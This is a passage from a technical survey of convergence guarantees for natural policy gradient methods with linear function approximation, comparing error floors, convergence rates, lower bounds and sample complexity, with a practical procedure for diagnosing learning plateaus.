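D_k − D_{k+1} ≥ η[(1−γ)Δ_k − B_k] − η²b²W²/2.

Summing over K iterations cancels the intermediate divergences. A uniform initial policy has D_0 ≤ log|A|, and therefore

(1/K) Σ_{k<K} Δ_k ≤ 1/(1−γ) · [log|A|/(ηK) + ηb²W²/2 + B].

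The step size that minimises the right side is η = √(2 log|A|/K)/(bW). With it, the average gap is at most

bW√(2 log|A|/K)/(1−γ) + B/(1−γ).

The theorem states this bound for the best policy, but the proof bounds the average. Without statistical error, B is at most 2√(|A|ε_bias), so the floor is 2 · √(4 · 0.0001)/0.1 = 0.4.

Both the regret proof and the linear-rate proof must handle the predicted gain Ĝ_k under d*. The linear-rate proof converts the gain into an improvement in value, which introduces the next policy's visits, the factor ϑ and the error A. The regret proof uses only the fact that a small step cannot produce a large gain. The gain minus KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k)/η is at most ηb²W²/2 in every state.

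The step size η cannot grow because the term ηb²W²/2 grows with it. Even with a fixed η this term never disappears, so η has to shrink like 1/√K, and the user has to choose the number of iterations K in advance. The resulting rate is 1/√K. For b = 1, W = 10 and four actions, the part that depends on K is 166.5/√K. It falls below 0.1 after about 2.8 million iterations, compared with 51 for the corresponding term in Theorem 3.

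The bound W on the norm of the weight vector also affects the number of iterations. In a tabular problem with 400 state-action pairs, all the weights may be close to 10. W then has to be about 200, which requires 400 times as many iterations as W = 10. A smaller W reduces the number of iterations the guarantee requires but may raise ε_bias, because w* is the best fit among vectors of norm at most W. Yuan and colleagues need neither bound for their iteration guarantees.

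The slower theorem can still give the smaller bound on the gap quite early. With W = 10 and the errors in the table, its regret bound guarantees a gap of at most 4.3 for a run planned for 1,800 iterations, slightly below the floor of Theorem 3. For a run of 100 iterations, the regret bound is 17, which is more than the maximum value, while the bound in Theorem 3 is already within 0.001 of its floor.

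Part of the difference between 0.4 and 4.4 might seem to come from using ε_bias in one theorem and ε_approx in the other. Giving both proofs the assumptions of Theorem 3 removes that difference. B is then at most 2√(Cε_approx), and the regret argument has a floor of

2√(Cε_approx)/(1−γ) = 0.4.

The linear-rate proof gives exactly ϑ + 1 = 11 times as much. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, the factor is ϑ√C_ρ + 1 = 21. Yuan and colleagues mention a very pessimistic bound on this extra factor, |S|²/(1−γ)², which is a million for 100 states and γ = 0.9.

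The NPG version lacks the factor 2√|A| and has a floor of √ε_bias/(1−γ), or 0.1. It also covers neural policies if log π_θ has bounded curvature. Agarwal and colleagues expected that a faster rate with features would require stronger conditions on the errors at each iteration. The linear-rate theorems do add such conditions, through C_ρ, C or an assumption about the next policy's states.

### What entropy regularisation changes

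Cayci and colleagues also avoid measuring the progress of each step. For regularised Q-NPG, their floor is

2√(|A|rε_approx)/(1−γ)^1.5, where r = max d*(s)/(|A|ν(s,a)).

Agarwal and colleagues have exactly the same floor in a corollary that replaces ε_bias by its bound in terms of ε_approx. The entropy bonus therefore leaves the formula unchanged and improves the rate, because it adds a term that shrinks the divergence D_k at every iteration. The part of the bound that depends on the number of iterations becomes

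2R²(1 + log K)/((1−γ)λK),

where R limits the length of the fitted weights.

This rate is better only when K is large, and because λ is in the denominator, a small λ can make the required K very large. With R = 10, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, the term falls below 0.1 after 37 million iterations, compared with 2.8 million without regularisation. The regularised method needs fewer iterations only for targets below roughly 0.006, far below the possible regularisation bias of 0.14. With λ = 0.1, the term falls below 0.1 after 3.2 million iterations, but the bias may be as large as 1.4.

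The comparison policy is also different. It is the best regularised policy within the log-linear class, so comparing this result with the other entries requires a separate bound on what the class can represent.

For NPG without a chosen ν, the data come from the current policy and the floor is

√(2ε_approx · max_s[d*(s)/ρ(s)]/((1−γ)³p_min)),

where p_min is the smallest probability that any of the policies gives to any action. With four actions p_min is at most 0.25, so the floor is at least 0.9 in the setting of the table, and it is 4.5 for p_min = 0.01. Cayci and colleagues give another bound that depends only on log(1/p_min), which looks much better for small λ. However, it contains the term 2 log(1/(p_min(1−γ)))/(1−γ) even when the critic is exact. At γ = 0.9 with four actions this is at least 74, so the bound is empty for any λ that one would use in practice.

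### How Alfano and Rebeschini avoid √C_ρ

The linear rate requires a bound on A, the critic's error over the states that the next policy visits. Theorem 1 assumes a small error only under d*. Yuan and colleagues therefore move the error from one distribution to the other with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If e(s) is the average absolute error over the actions in state s, then

Σ_s d_{k+1}(s)e(s) ≤ √(Σ_s d*(s)[d_{k+1}(s)/d*(s)]²) · √(Σ_s d*(s)e(s)²).

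The first root is at most √C_ρ. Since the recursion multiplies A by ϑ, the floor contains ϑ√C_ρ.

Alfano and Rebeschini assume what this step would have to prove. In their theorem, ε_bias bounds the mean squared error of the best fit under d* and also under the next policy's states, with uniform actions in both cases. A and B are then both at most

τ = 2√(|A|κε_stat/(1−γ)) + 2√(|A|ε_bias),

and no coefficient for the change of states is necessary.

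As noted earlier, the floor printed in their theorem is smaller than their proof supports. Their recursion adds (1 + 1/ϑ)τ/(1−γ) per iteration, which leads to a floor of (ϑ+1)τ/(1−γ). Without statistical error that is

2(ϑ+1)√(|A|ε_bias)/(1−γ),

or 4.4 in the table. The theorem prints 2ϑ in place of 2(ϑ+1), which gives 4.0, as if B were zero. The correction is 10% at ϑ = 10 and 1% at ϑ = 100, so it hardly affects the comparison with other theorems.

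Whether the stronger assumption lowers the floor depends on which states the critic gets wrong. Suppose the comparison policy spends 0.9 of its time in state u and 0.1 in state v, while the next policy spends 0.1 in u and 0.9 in v. Then C_ρ is at least 8.1. Let the critic be exact in u and have a mean squared error of 0.001 in v. The error under d* is 0.0001, and with C_ρ = 8.1 Theorem 1 gives a floor of 11.8. The error under the next policy's state distribution is 0.0009, so the ε_bias of Alfano and Rebeschini has to be 0.0009, and their floor is 13.2. Leaving out √C_ρ doesn't lower the floor here, because the same mismatch between the state distributions raises ε_bias.

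If the error is in u instead, with a mean square of 0.00011, it is 0.0001 under d* and 0.000011 under the next policy. Alfano and Rebeschini's floor is then 4.4, while Theorem 1's remains 11.8 because C_ρ allows for the worst location of the error. Their assumption can also hold when C_ρ is infinite.

The relative condition number in this theorem has to cover the states visited by every policy the algorithm produces, whereas κ in Theorem 1 involves only d*. But choosing ν from the smallest ellipsoid around the features gives κ ≤ m for every state distribution at once, so with that ν the extra condition doesn't raise the bound on κ. The transfer error has no such guarantee, because a large step may take the next policy into states that the fitting data barely cover.

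### The next policy's states in the average-reward theorem

Arda and Eryilmaz treat this shift with two separate coefficients. Both are second moments of density ratios under the current policy's state-action distribution. C₊ covers the next policy's pairs and C_* those of the optimal policy. Their floor,

2(χ√C₊ + √C_*)(√ε_stat + √ε_approx),

shows that the mismatch with the next policy matters most, since only √C₊ has the factor χ. With χ = 10, reducing C₊ from 4 to 1 lowers the floor in the table from 0.44 to 0.24. Reducing C_* from 4 to 1 lowers it only to 0.42.

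Theorem 3 requires C to cover four distributions, but two are enough here because the data come from the current policy. Averaging the ratio of the next policy's state-action frequencies to the current policy's, over the current policy's actions, gives the ratio of their state frequencies. Averaging cannot increase a second moment, so C₊ also covers the distribution that combines the next policy's states with the current policy's actions. Likewise, C_* also covers the distribution that combines the optimal policy's states with the current policy's actions.

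The drawback is that there is no starting distribution ν to keep the coefficients finite. Giving every action a probability of at least x/|A| at all times is enough to bound them. Both coefficients are then at most |A|/(xd_min), where d_min is the smallest long-run frequency of any state under any policy. With four actions, x = 0.1 and d_min = 0.05, the bound is 800 and the guaranteed floor rises from 0.44 to 6.2, although no average reward exceeds 1. The forced exploration also adds a bias of order x.

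## Is the floor real or a product of the proof?

A floor of 4.4 in a theorem means only that the proof cannot rule out a final gap of 4.4. Researchers have shown that part of the floor is real by finding problems in which the algorithm, or every algorithm, ends with a gap of that size. They have also shown that part of it is avoidable by finding better proofs or better methods under the same assumptions. The two kinds of result mostly concern different factors of the floor.

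### Accurate features that do not help

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) constructed problems where a few samples are not enough to find a good policy, even though the features fit every policy's action-values closely. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) reduced the construction to a single state.

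There are N actions, one with reward 1 and the others with reward 0. Without features, no strategy can guarantee finding the good action in fewer than (N+1)/2 tries on average. Features can be added by giving each action a vector of length 1, with the inner product of any two different vectors at most ε in absolute value. If action i is the good one, using its feature vector as the weights predicts exactly 1 for action i and between −ε and ε for the others, so a linear model fits every reward to within ε. The same features work whichever action is good, so they give no information about which one it is, and the search still takes (N+1)/2 tries on average.

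Random directions in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and m ≥ 8 log(N)/ε² features are enough to represent N nearly orthogonal vectors. For a million actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 11,000 features. Even with a model that is accurate to 0.1 everywhere, and one action that beats all others by 1, a learner then needs 500,000 tries to find that action.

The full construction of Du and colleagues is a binary tree with H levels, in which a single leaf has reward 1. Whatever the policy, at most one state-action pair per level has a non-zero action-value, namely the one on the path to that leaf. Nearly orthogonal features therefore fit the action-values of every policy to within ε. To return a policy within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9, any algorithm needs a number of runs of order

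min(2^H, exp(mε²/16)).

The transitions are deterministic and the learner knows them, so only the location of the reward is unknown. Du and colleagues add that almost any random choice of features leads to a hard problem of this kind.

A good policy class doesn't remove the difficulty either. In another of their constructions, the best action in each state is an exact linear function of the features, with a margin between it and the alternative. Finding a policy within 1/4 of the optimum still takes on the order of min(2^H, 2^m) runs. This matters for log-linear policies because they can come arbitrarily close to the optimal policy here if each level of the tree has its own weights.

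### The price of a factor √m

The hardness disappears if the learner accepts a larger error. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, for any features, a learner can find an action within

2ε(1 + √(2m))

of the best by trying at most 4m log log m + 16 actions, however many there are. With 10 features and ε = 0.01, that means 49 tries and an error of about 0.11.

The method uses almost the same ellipsoid around the feature vectors that gave κ ≤ m for the relative condition number. It yields a small set of actions and weights ν on them such that φᵀΣ_ν⁻¹φ ≤ 2m for every action's feature vector φ, where Σ_ν is the second-moment matrix under ν. The learner tries these actions and fits the rewards by least squares. Write Δ(a) for the misfit of the best linear model at action a, which is at most ε in size. The misfits shift the prediction at φ by

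Σ_a ν(a)Δ(a) φᵀΣ_ν⁻¹φ(a) ≤ ε√(φᵀΣ_ν⁻¹φ) ≤ ε√(2m),

where the first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Adding the misfit at φ itself gives a prediction error of at most ε(1 + √(2m)). Choosing the action with the highest prediction can cost twice that.

For targets much below ε√m, the search can take exponentially long. If the target is t times ε, there are features for which every learner needs at least

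½ exp((m−1)/(8t²))

tries. Take m = 10,000. A target of 2ε may then require more than 10^135 tries, and a target of 10ε at least 134,000. At 100ε the formula no longer gives any restriction, and at 285ε the least-squares method needs fewer than 89,000 tries.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, explain the two regimes by whether the features are informative about the rewards. One can construct the hard features without knowing anything about the rewards, so they are only as accurate as many uninformative features would be. This construction requires ε√m ≥ √(8 log N), or about 10.5 for a million actions. If few features fit the rewards closely, they must depend on the rewards and so help to find the best action. For a target error of 1/4, Van Roy and Dong prove that learning is efficient whenever ε√m ≤ 0.01. This leaves a wide gap between the two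 conditions, although they chose 0.01 for simplicity and their full condition is weaker.

Lattimore and colleagues note that in ordinary regression, where the test points come from the same distribution as the data, the mean squared error after n samples is of order m/n + ε², with no factor of m on ε². The factor √m comes from choosing the action with the highest prediction, which may be where the fit is worst.

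The features determine how much of the √m factor applies. Lattimore and colleagues define λ_q as the largest possible ratio between a linear function's maximum size over all actions and its maximum size over q tested actions, when those q actions are chosen to make this ratio as small as possible. With q tests, no learner can guarantee an estimation error of ε(1 + λ_q) or less for every action, but any error above ε(1 + 2λ_q) is achievable. If the features only sort the actions into m groups, testing one action per group gives λ_m = 1, so the √m factor disappears.

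These lower bounds apply to the number of samples, so they do not show that NPG stops at its floor when the regression is solved perfectly. Suppose the features of the million actions are random and the critic is the exact least-squares fit with all actions weighted equally. The critic predicts about 0.011 for the good action and less than a tenth of that for any other, so Q-NPG with this critic converges to the good action. The approximation error ε_approx is 0.000001 and C is 1,000,000, so the regret argument gives a floor of 2√(Cε_approx) = 2, although no gap in this one-step problem exceeds 1. But a learner that tries 10,000 random actions misses the good one with probability 0.99, in which case all its observed rewards are zero and so is the fit.

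### One horizon factor instead of two

In problems with many steps, Lattimore and colleagues obtain a gap of order ε√m/(1−γ)² from approximate policy iteration with a simulator. A small change to the update rule removes one factor of 1/(1−γ) while keeping the policy stationary, although they believed that 1/(1−γ)² could not be improved. The tight examples for policy iteration show that it cannot be improved for greedy updates.

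Weisz, György and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs*, call the method CAPI. It assumes that the critic is off by at most a known ε. In each state it switches to the action with the highest estimate only if

max_a Q̂_k(s,a) − ε > Q̂_k(s,π_k(s)) + ε,

and otherwise keeps the current action. If it switches, the new action is truly better under Q_k. The policy therefore never gets worse in any state, so V_{k+1} ≥ V_k. If it does not switch, the current action's estimate is within 2ε of the highest, so its true value is within 4ε of the best. In both cases

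T_*V_k ≤ T_{k+1}V_k + 4ε.

In the proof for policy iteration, the second horizon factor came from the possibility that the new policy is worse than the old one. That term is now at most zero, and the recursion becomes

a(k+1) ≤ γa(k) + 4ε,

with a floor of 4ε/(1−γ). Weisz and colleagues state the result as 5ε/(1−γ) after log(ε)/log(γ) iterations, which includes what remains of the initial gap. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this guarantees a gap of at most 5 after 459 iterations, compared with a floor of 200 for ordinary policy iteration.

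The improvement requires more memory. Where the policy keeps an old action, an agent can find that action only by going back through earlier critics, so the method has to store about one effective horizon's worth of them. Non-stationary policies have the same memory overhead, but in this setting the features also have to fit the values of non-stationary policies, which can make ε much larger.

Weisz and colleagues then combine CAPI with linear features and a simulator that can return only to states it has already visited. The critic is reliable only where the features resemble those already tested, so the planner updates the policy only in such states and adds new test points when it reaches other states. The table compares four planners, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column shows only the dependence on ε.

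| Planner | Simulator queries | Final gap | Policies evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-LSPI (Lattimore and colleagues) | m/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | ε√m/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε) |
| Confident MC-LSPI | m²/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | ε√m/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε) |
| Confident MC-Politex | m/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁵) | ε√m/(1−γ) | 1/ε² |
| CAPI-QPI-Plan (Weisz and colleagues) | m/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | ε√m/(1−γ) | log(1/ε) |

Politex chooses actions by a softmax of the summed past critics, which is essentially the Q-NPG update with a constant step size. It reaches the same lower floor as CAPI, but at a 1/√k rate rather than a linear one.

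The remaining factors are real for the hardest problems with a given ε, where ε is the largest error of the best fit over all states, actions and deterministic policies. Weisz and colleagues prove that a planner that guarantees a gap of t·ε/(1−γ) needs a number of queries exponential in m/t², even if it can query any state. So, up to logarithmic factors, no planner with a polynomial number of queries can guarantee a gap smaller than ε√m/(1−γ).

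### Policy gradient with aggregated states

Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, compares policy gradient and policy iteration when both use the same features. The features sort the states into groups, and the policy and the critic treat all states in a group alike. Let ε_agg be the largest difference in any action's value between two states in the same group, under any such policy.

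Policy gradient methods generally converge to stationary points, where no small change within the policy class raises the value to first order. Russo proves that every such point has a gap of at most

2ε_agg/(1−γ)

in every state, provided that runs sometimes start in each group. At a stationary point, the policy takes the action with the highest average value in each group, weighted by how often it visits the states. Compare that action with any alternative. There must be at least one state in the group where the chosen action is no worse. Moving from that state to another changes the value of each of the two actions by at most ε_agg, so the chosen action is within 2ε_agg of the best everywhere in the group. A loss of at most 2ε_agg per decision adds up to 2ε_agg/(1−γ).

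Policy iteration with the same groups can end up with a gap of

γε_agg/(4(1−γ)²).

For γ = 0.99 and ε_agg = 0.01, that is about 25, while the bound for policy gradient is 2. Russo's example extends the chain in which the agent can move towards the endpoint or stay at a cost. Each state gets a copy with the same transitions, but the reward for staying in the copy is ε_agg higher. The critic averages the two and overestimates the reward for staying in the original state by ε_agg/2, so the features now produce the errors that an adversary had to supply in the original chain. Policy iteration alternates between two bad policies forever. In a simulation with 200 states, it found an optimal policy in its second iteration and then lost it, while projected gradient ascent converged to the optimum.

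Policy gradient differs from policy iteration in two ways that matter here. It weights states by how often the current policy visits them, and it takes small steps. Changing only the weights isn't enough to fix policy iteration. Russo constructs another chain, with 400 states in the simulation, in which policy iteration with visit-based weights still cycles through bad policies. After a greedy step the agent visits different states, so the weights used for the fit no longer match the states it visits. With both changes, policy iteration becomes equivalent to a policy gradient method (the Frank–Wolfe variant, which takes the same mixing steps as CPI).

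The result is consistent with practical experience. Russo cites Tetris, where methods that searched directly for policies scored far higher than approximate policy iteration, and similar findings for ambulance redeployment and battery storage.

NPG shares the advantage when its steps are small and constant. Russo notes that the regret bound of Agarwal and colleagues becomes 2ε_agg√|A|/(1−γ) for aggregated states, which is 2.8 in the example. With growing steps, the answer depends on how fast they grow. If the growth factor itself keeps increasing, the latest critic eventually outweighs all earlier ones together. Given the same fitted values, Q-NPG then makes the same choices as policy iteration and enters the same cycle, provided the cost of staying is lowered slightly to avoid ties. If the steps grow by 1/γ with γ = 0.99, the earlier critics together outweigh the latest by 99 to 1, and Russo's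 example does not settle what happens.

Russo's proof relies on aggregation because changing the policy in one group does not change it in any other. With general linear features, a change that helps in one state can do harm in a distant one. The result also does not establish how long convergence takes, which can depend heavily on how rarely runs start in some group. Because ε_agg is the largest error over all policies in the class, even the lower bound of 2 can be far above the true gap, which was zero in the simulation.

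For more general policy classes, one can directly assume that stationary points are nearly optimal within the class. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) does this with a condition called variational gradient dominance, which requires that the gap to the best policy in the class is at most a constant times the largest first-order improvement available within the class, plus a small residual. This condition replaces the assumption that the class can closely represent each update. Policy mirror descent then converges to the best policy in the class, up to the residual, but at a sublinear rate. The bound does not cover the gap between that policy and the true optimum.

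### When the order of the fitted values decides

All the floors so far depend on the size of the critic's error. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* that, in single-state problems, the size of the error does not determine whether the method reaches the optimum.

They consider log-linear policies with exact rewards r(a) and a constant step size. Their version of NPG fits the rewards by least squares with the raw features and equal weight on all actions, which in the terms used here is Q-NPG. The true rewards never change, so the fit r̂ is the same at every iteration, and the log-odds of action a against action b change by η[r̂(a) − r̂(b)] each time. The policy therefore converges to the best action a* from every starting point if and only if

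r̂(a*) > r̂(a) for all other actions a.

If the condition holds, the gap shrinks linearly to zero, without a floor.

Take three actions with rewards 9, 8 and 7 and a single feature with values 3, 2 and 1. (Dividing the rewards by 10 would bring them into [0,1] and only change the scale.) The least-squares weight is

(3·9 + 2·8 + 1·7)/(9 + 4 + 1) = 50/14 = 3.57,

so the fitted rewards are 10.7, 7.1 and 3.6. The errors are 1.7, −0.9 and −3.4, with a root mean square of 2.3. No policy has a gap above 2, so the typical error is larger than the worst possible gap. But the best action has the highest fitted value. With η = 1 and a uniform start, the gap is 0.029 after one iteration and 0.00000002 after five.

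The theorems' bounds do not reflect this. For equally weighted actions, C is 3 and ε_approx is 5.14, so the regret argument gives a floor of 2√(3·5.14) = 7.9. The linear-rate theorem for Q-NPG gives twice that, even though ϑ is 1 in a problem with one state. The misfit even speeds up convergence, because the fit overstates the best action's lead as 3.57 instead of 1, and the gap therefore shrinks like e^(−3.57k) instead of e^(−k).

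Part of the discrepancy comes from taking absolute values. The error term B in the regret argument counts errors in both directions, but the proof only needs to account for the critic underestimating the comparison policy's lead. In the example, the best action has the largest overestimate, so this never happens and B can be set to zero. Agarwal and colleagues had already used such a one-sided error. Mei and colleagues object that it depends on the whole run and is hard to check in advance, whereas the ordering condition involves only the features and the rewards.

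Three of their examples have two features and four actions, with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6. They differ only in which feature vector each action has. The table also includes plain policy gradient, from one particular starting point.

| Fitted rewards | Root mean squared error | Q-NPG reaches | Plain policy gradient reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4, −0.8, −2.2, 1.6 | 7.12 | 9 | 9 |
| 4, −2, −1, 2 | 7.16 | 9 | 8 |
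| −0.6, 3.6, −1.8, 1.2 | 7.28 | 8 | 9 |

The errors are almost equal, but the outcomes differ. Even where Q-NPG fails, it loses only 1. It converges to the action with the highest fitted value, so its loss is at most the underestimate of the best action plus the overestimate of the chosen one, which is 9.6 − 4.4 = 5.2 in the last example. Small errors therefore guarantee a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the errors are large.

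A different condition applies to plain policy gradient, because it does not use the regression. Mei and colleagues show that it converges to the best action if some linear function of the features ranks all the actions correctly and each feature vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Without the condition on inner products, plain policy gradient can fail even when the features fit the rewards exactly. It can also be much slower than Q-NPG. In the plotted runs for the first example, Q-NPG took 85 iterations and plain policy gradient took 8.5 million.

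### Beyond a single state

Mei and colleagues leave general decision problems open. With several states, changing the policy changes both the action-values and the states in the regression data, so a ranking of actions that is correct now may be wrong a few iterations later.

One direction carries over easily to policy iteration. If the critic's highest-ranked action is the best under Q_k in every state at every iteration, the greedy step is the same as with an exact critic. The gap then shrinks by a factor of γ per iteration with no floor, however large the critic's errors are. But this is a condition on the whole run, and nobody can check it from the features alone.

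In the problem with states x and y, which the features cannot distinguish, the final gap can depend heavily on the starting policy. Q-NPG ended with a gap of 4, most of the floor given by the regret argument, when it started from a policy that rarely goes right. If it instead starts from a policy that goes right with probability 0.99, going right is still worth 1 more in y than in x, and the mean squared error tends to 0.09. Yet the critic ranks right above left, which is correct in both states under this policy, and Q-NPG converges to the optimal policy of always going right. The regret argument gives a floor of 2 · 0.3/0.1 = 6 even with C = 1, although the actual gap tends to 0.

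### Can a linear rate come with the small floor?

Yuan and colleagues obtain an error floor larger than that of Agarwal and colleagues by a factor of about ϑ or ϑ√C_ρ, and they ask whether inexact NPG with log-linear policies can converge linearly to the smaller floor.

If the critic's largest error is known, CAPI comes close to a positive answer. For γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, its floor is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the regret argument and 2.2 for PMD with increasing step sizes and ϑ = 10. But CAPI is a form of policy iteration, not NPG, and its test requires a bound on the error in every state, which regression does not provide.

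Using growing steps to reach the higher floor quickly and then switching to small constant steps does not give NPG a linear rate to the lower floor. The regret bound for the second phase depends on the divergence from the comparison policy at the switch, and the linear-rate proof does not guarantee that this divergence is small. Even if it were small, the second phase would still converge at the 1/√k rate.

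Entropy regularisation is a partial improvement. Cayci and colleagues use it to reach the floor of the regret analysis, apart from the regularisation bias, at a rate of log(k)/k. Arda and Eryilmaz's linear-rate theorem (October 2026) still contains the mismatch factor χ.

Russo's examples suggest that the smaller floor cannot be guaranteed when steps are nearly greedy, because such steps do incur the extra horizon factor for some features. The examples don't rule out the smaller floor for step-size schedules that grow by a factor of only 1/γ, under which earlier critics keep most of the weight. Ruling it out there would take a problem in which such a schedule keeps the gap near ϑ times the smaller floor for the whole run. The earlier example attains the factor ϑ in only a single update, and the same loss would have to recur at every iteration to produce a floor.

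## Running the method and finding the cause of a plateau

In practice, a user can see that the average return has stopped rising, but not how far it is from the optimum. The critic may have too little data, the features may not fit the values, the data may miss important states, or the steps may be too small. Each cause has its own remedy, and trying the wrong one can waste time and compute.

### The procedure

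For Q-NPG with a log-linear policy, the linear-rate theorems of Yuan and colleagues lead to these steps:

1. Choose the distribution ν from which the fitting runs start, giving every state-action pair a positive probability so that C is finite. Without a simulator, one can follow an earlier policy for a random number of steps and then draw one action uniformly, but this covers only states that earlier policies reach.
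2. Fit the critic by stochastic gradient descent on N sampled values. Start from zero weights, use a learning rate of 1/(2b²), where b is the length of the longest feature vector, and average the iterates.
3. Update θ ← θ + ηw. From a uniform policy, the first η can be (1−γ)log|A|/γ, and each later one is 1/γ times the one before. Computing with logarithms of probabilities avoids overflow.
4. Stop when the shrinking part of the bound is small compared with the floor.
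5. Evaluate the last few policies on fresh runs and keep the best, because an update with an inexact critic can lower the value.

With γ = 0.9 and ϑ = 10, the shrinking part is 20·0.9^k, which drops below a tenth of the 4.4 floor from the earlier comparison after 37 iterations. Usually ϑ is unknown, but Yuan and colleagues point out that the user knows the rate in advance when ρ is the stationary distribution of an optimal policy, because the rate is then γ. The analysis can choose this ρ because the fitting runs start from ν. For any other start distribution, the user still has to evaluate policies. At γ = 0.9, stopping a run after 88 steps changes its discounted return by less than 0.001. Returns lie between 0 and 10, so the mean of 10,000 runs has a standard error of at most 0.05.

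The batch size can vary between iterations. The recursion multiplies an error made j iterations before the end by α^j, and the square root of ε_stat is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size. For a fixed total number of samples, the weighted sum of these square-root errors is smallest when the batch size grows by a factor of α^(−2/3) per iteration, or 7% for α = 0.9. Over 51 iterations, this schedule needs 42% fewer samples than equal batches to get the same statistical contribution to the bound.

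### When to stop improving the fit

More data lowers ε_stat but does not change ε_approx. The table shows the floor for Q-NPG with ε_approx = 0.0001, C = 4, ϑ = 10 and γ = 0.9. The third column uses the sum of the square roots of the two errors, as in the theorem, and the last column uses the square root of their sum, which gives a tighter bound.

| ε_stat | Samples per fit, relative | Floor, roots added | Floor, root of the sum |
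|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| 0.000025 | 4 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.00000001 | 10,000 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

In the last column, quadrupling the data lowers the floor by 1.3, and unlimited data beyond that lowers it by only another 0.5. Once ε_stat is about a quarter of ε_approx, improving the features or coverage is more promising than collecting more data.

Arda and Eryilmaz build a similar rule into their average-reward theorem. The target gap ε has to be at least four times the part of the floor that comes from ε_approx. Their fit then stops at

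√ε_stat = ε/(8(χ√C₊ + √C_*)),

which equals √ε_approx at the smallest permitted target. The two critic errors together use up at most half of ε, and the other half is left for the optimisation.

### How many samples the theorems ask for

To come within ε of the approximation floor, Yuan and colleagues report that Q-NPG needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)^7 ε²) steps of interaction, up to logarithms, and NPG 1/((1−γ)^5 ε²). Both figures leave out ϑ and C, although their bounds contain them. We can put them back for Q-NPG as follows:

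- The fit has √ε_stat of order 1/((1−γ)²√N), and the floor multiplies this by √C·ϑ/(1−γ). Each fit therefore needs N of order Cϑ²/((1−γ)^6 ε²).
- The linear rate takes about ϑ iterations, times a logarithm.
- Each data point takes about 1/(1−γ) steps.

The product is Cϑ_ρ³/((1−γ)^7 ε²). Since ϑ_ρ is at least 1/(1−γ), the exponent of the horizon 1/(1−γ) is at least 10. The same correction raises the exponent for NPG from 5 to 8. At γ = 0.99, both printed figures are too small by a factor of a million, even if C = 1.

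NPG has a lower exponent because its result measures variation in the features differently, so the exponent does not mean that NPG needs less data. Both results assume that the features vary enough in every direction. For Q-NPG, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix under ν must be at least some σ > 0. For NPG, the condition applies to the centred features under the full fitting distribution and must hold for every policy. The fitting distribution is only guaranteed to contain a share 1−γ of ν. If we measure σ under the fitting distribution in both cases, the two error formulas agree up to a constant factor.

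The NPG condition also excludes some common features. If some weight vector w gives w·φ(s,a) = 1 for every pair, centring makes this product 0 for every pair, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. Tabular indicators and one indicator per action both have this problem. Dropping the redundant indicators fixes it without changing the set of policies.

Even then, the eigenvalue can become tiny. With two actions and a single indicator feature for "right", if the policy draws every action and goes right with probability p, the centred feature has second moment p(1−p). This is 0.0099 at p = 0.01 and tends to zero as p does. If the first action of each fitting run is instead drawn uniformly and γ = 0.9, the second moment never falls below 0.05.

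Yuan and colleagues repair the gradient bound in the analysis by Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2021). They also correct an NPG analysis by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), which applied an inequality to correlated random variables. They replace that step with an argument based on conditional expectations.

The table compares the orders of growth given by Yuan and colleagues and by Alfano and colleagues, with ϑ and the concentrability coefficient restored. Each entry is the amount of work needed to come within ε of that method's own error floor.

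| Method | Samples | Power of 1/(1−γ) if ϑ = 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-NPG, 1/√k rate (2021) | 1/((1−γ)^11 ε^6) | 11 |
| NPG, 1/k rate (2020) | 1/((1−γ)^7 ε³) | 7 |
| Q-NPG, linear rate | Cϑ³/((1−γ)^7 ε²) | 10 |
| NPG, linear rate | Cϑ³/((1−γ)^5 ε²) | 8 |
| AMPO, shallow network | C_v²ϑ⁵/((1−γ)^6 ε⁴) | 11 |

The AMPO entry has the caveats already mentioned, a fixed error floor and a possible further power of 1/ε.

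The powers of ε are more reliable than the powers of the horizon. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, remark that most analyses of discounted policy gradient treat 1/(1−γ) as a constant. Their own survey table lists the 2020 NPG result with a horizon exponent of 4, where Yuan and colleagues give 7. The table also includes an NPG variant by Mondal and Aggarwal that needs 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples to come within ε of a floor of √ε_bias/(1−γ), with no factor of ϑ. Their result assumes that the Fisher matrix stays invertible for every policy, and it shows that a sample complexity of 1/ε² is possible with the small floor. The linear rate reduces the number of policy updates, but it may not reduce the amount of data needed.

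### A critic with a matching lower bound

For average rewards, Arda and Eryilmaz also prove how much data any critic must use. Their learner sees a single run and cannot restart. Let t_mix be the number of steps needed for the state distribution to get close to the stationary one, for any policy and starting state. Their critic alternates between two phases. It first follows the policy for a few multiples of t_mix, so the current state-action pair is almost a fresh draw from the stationary distribution. It then follows the policy for a similar time and sums each reward minus an estimate of the average reward, which gives a sampled action-value for that pair.

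The length H of the second phase involves a trade-off that discounted problems do not have. A longer phase captures more of the action's effect, but it multiplies any error in the estimated average reward by H. If the estimate is the mean of the same rewards, the differences between the rewards and the estimate always sum to zero. Arda and Eryilmaz therefore estimate the average only from the later part of the rollouts.

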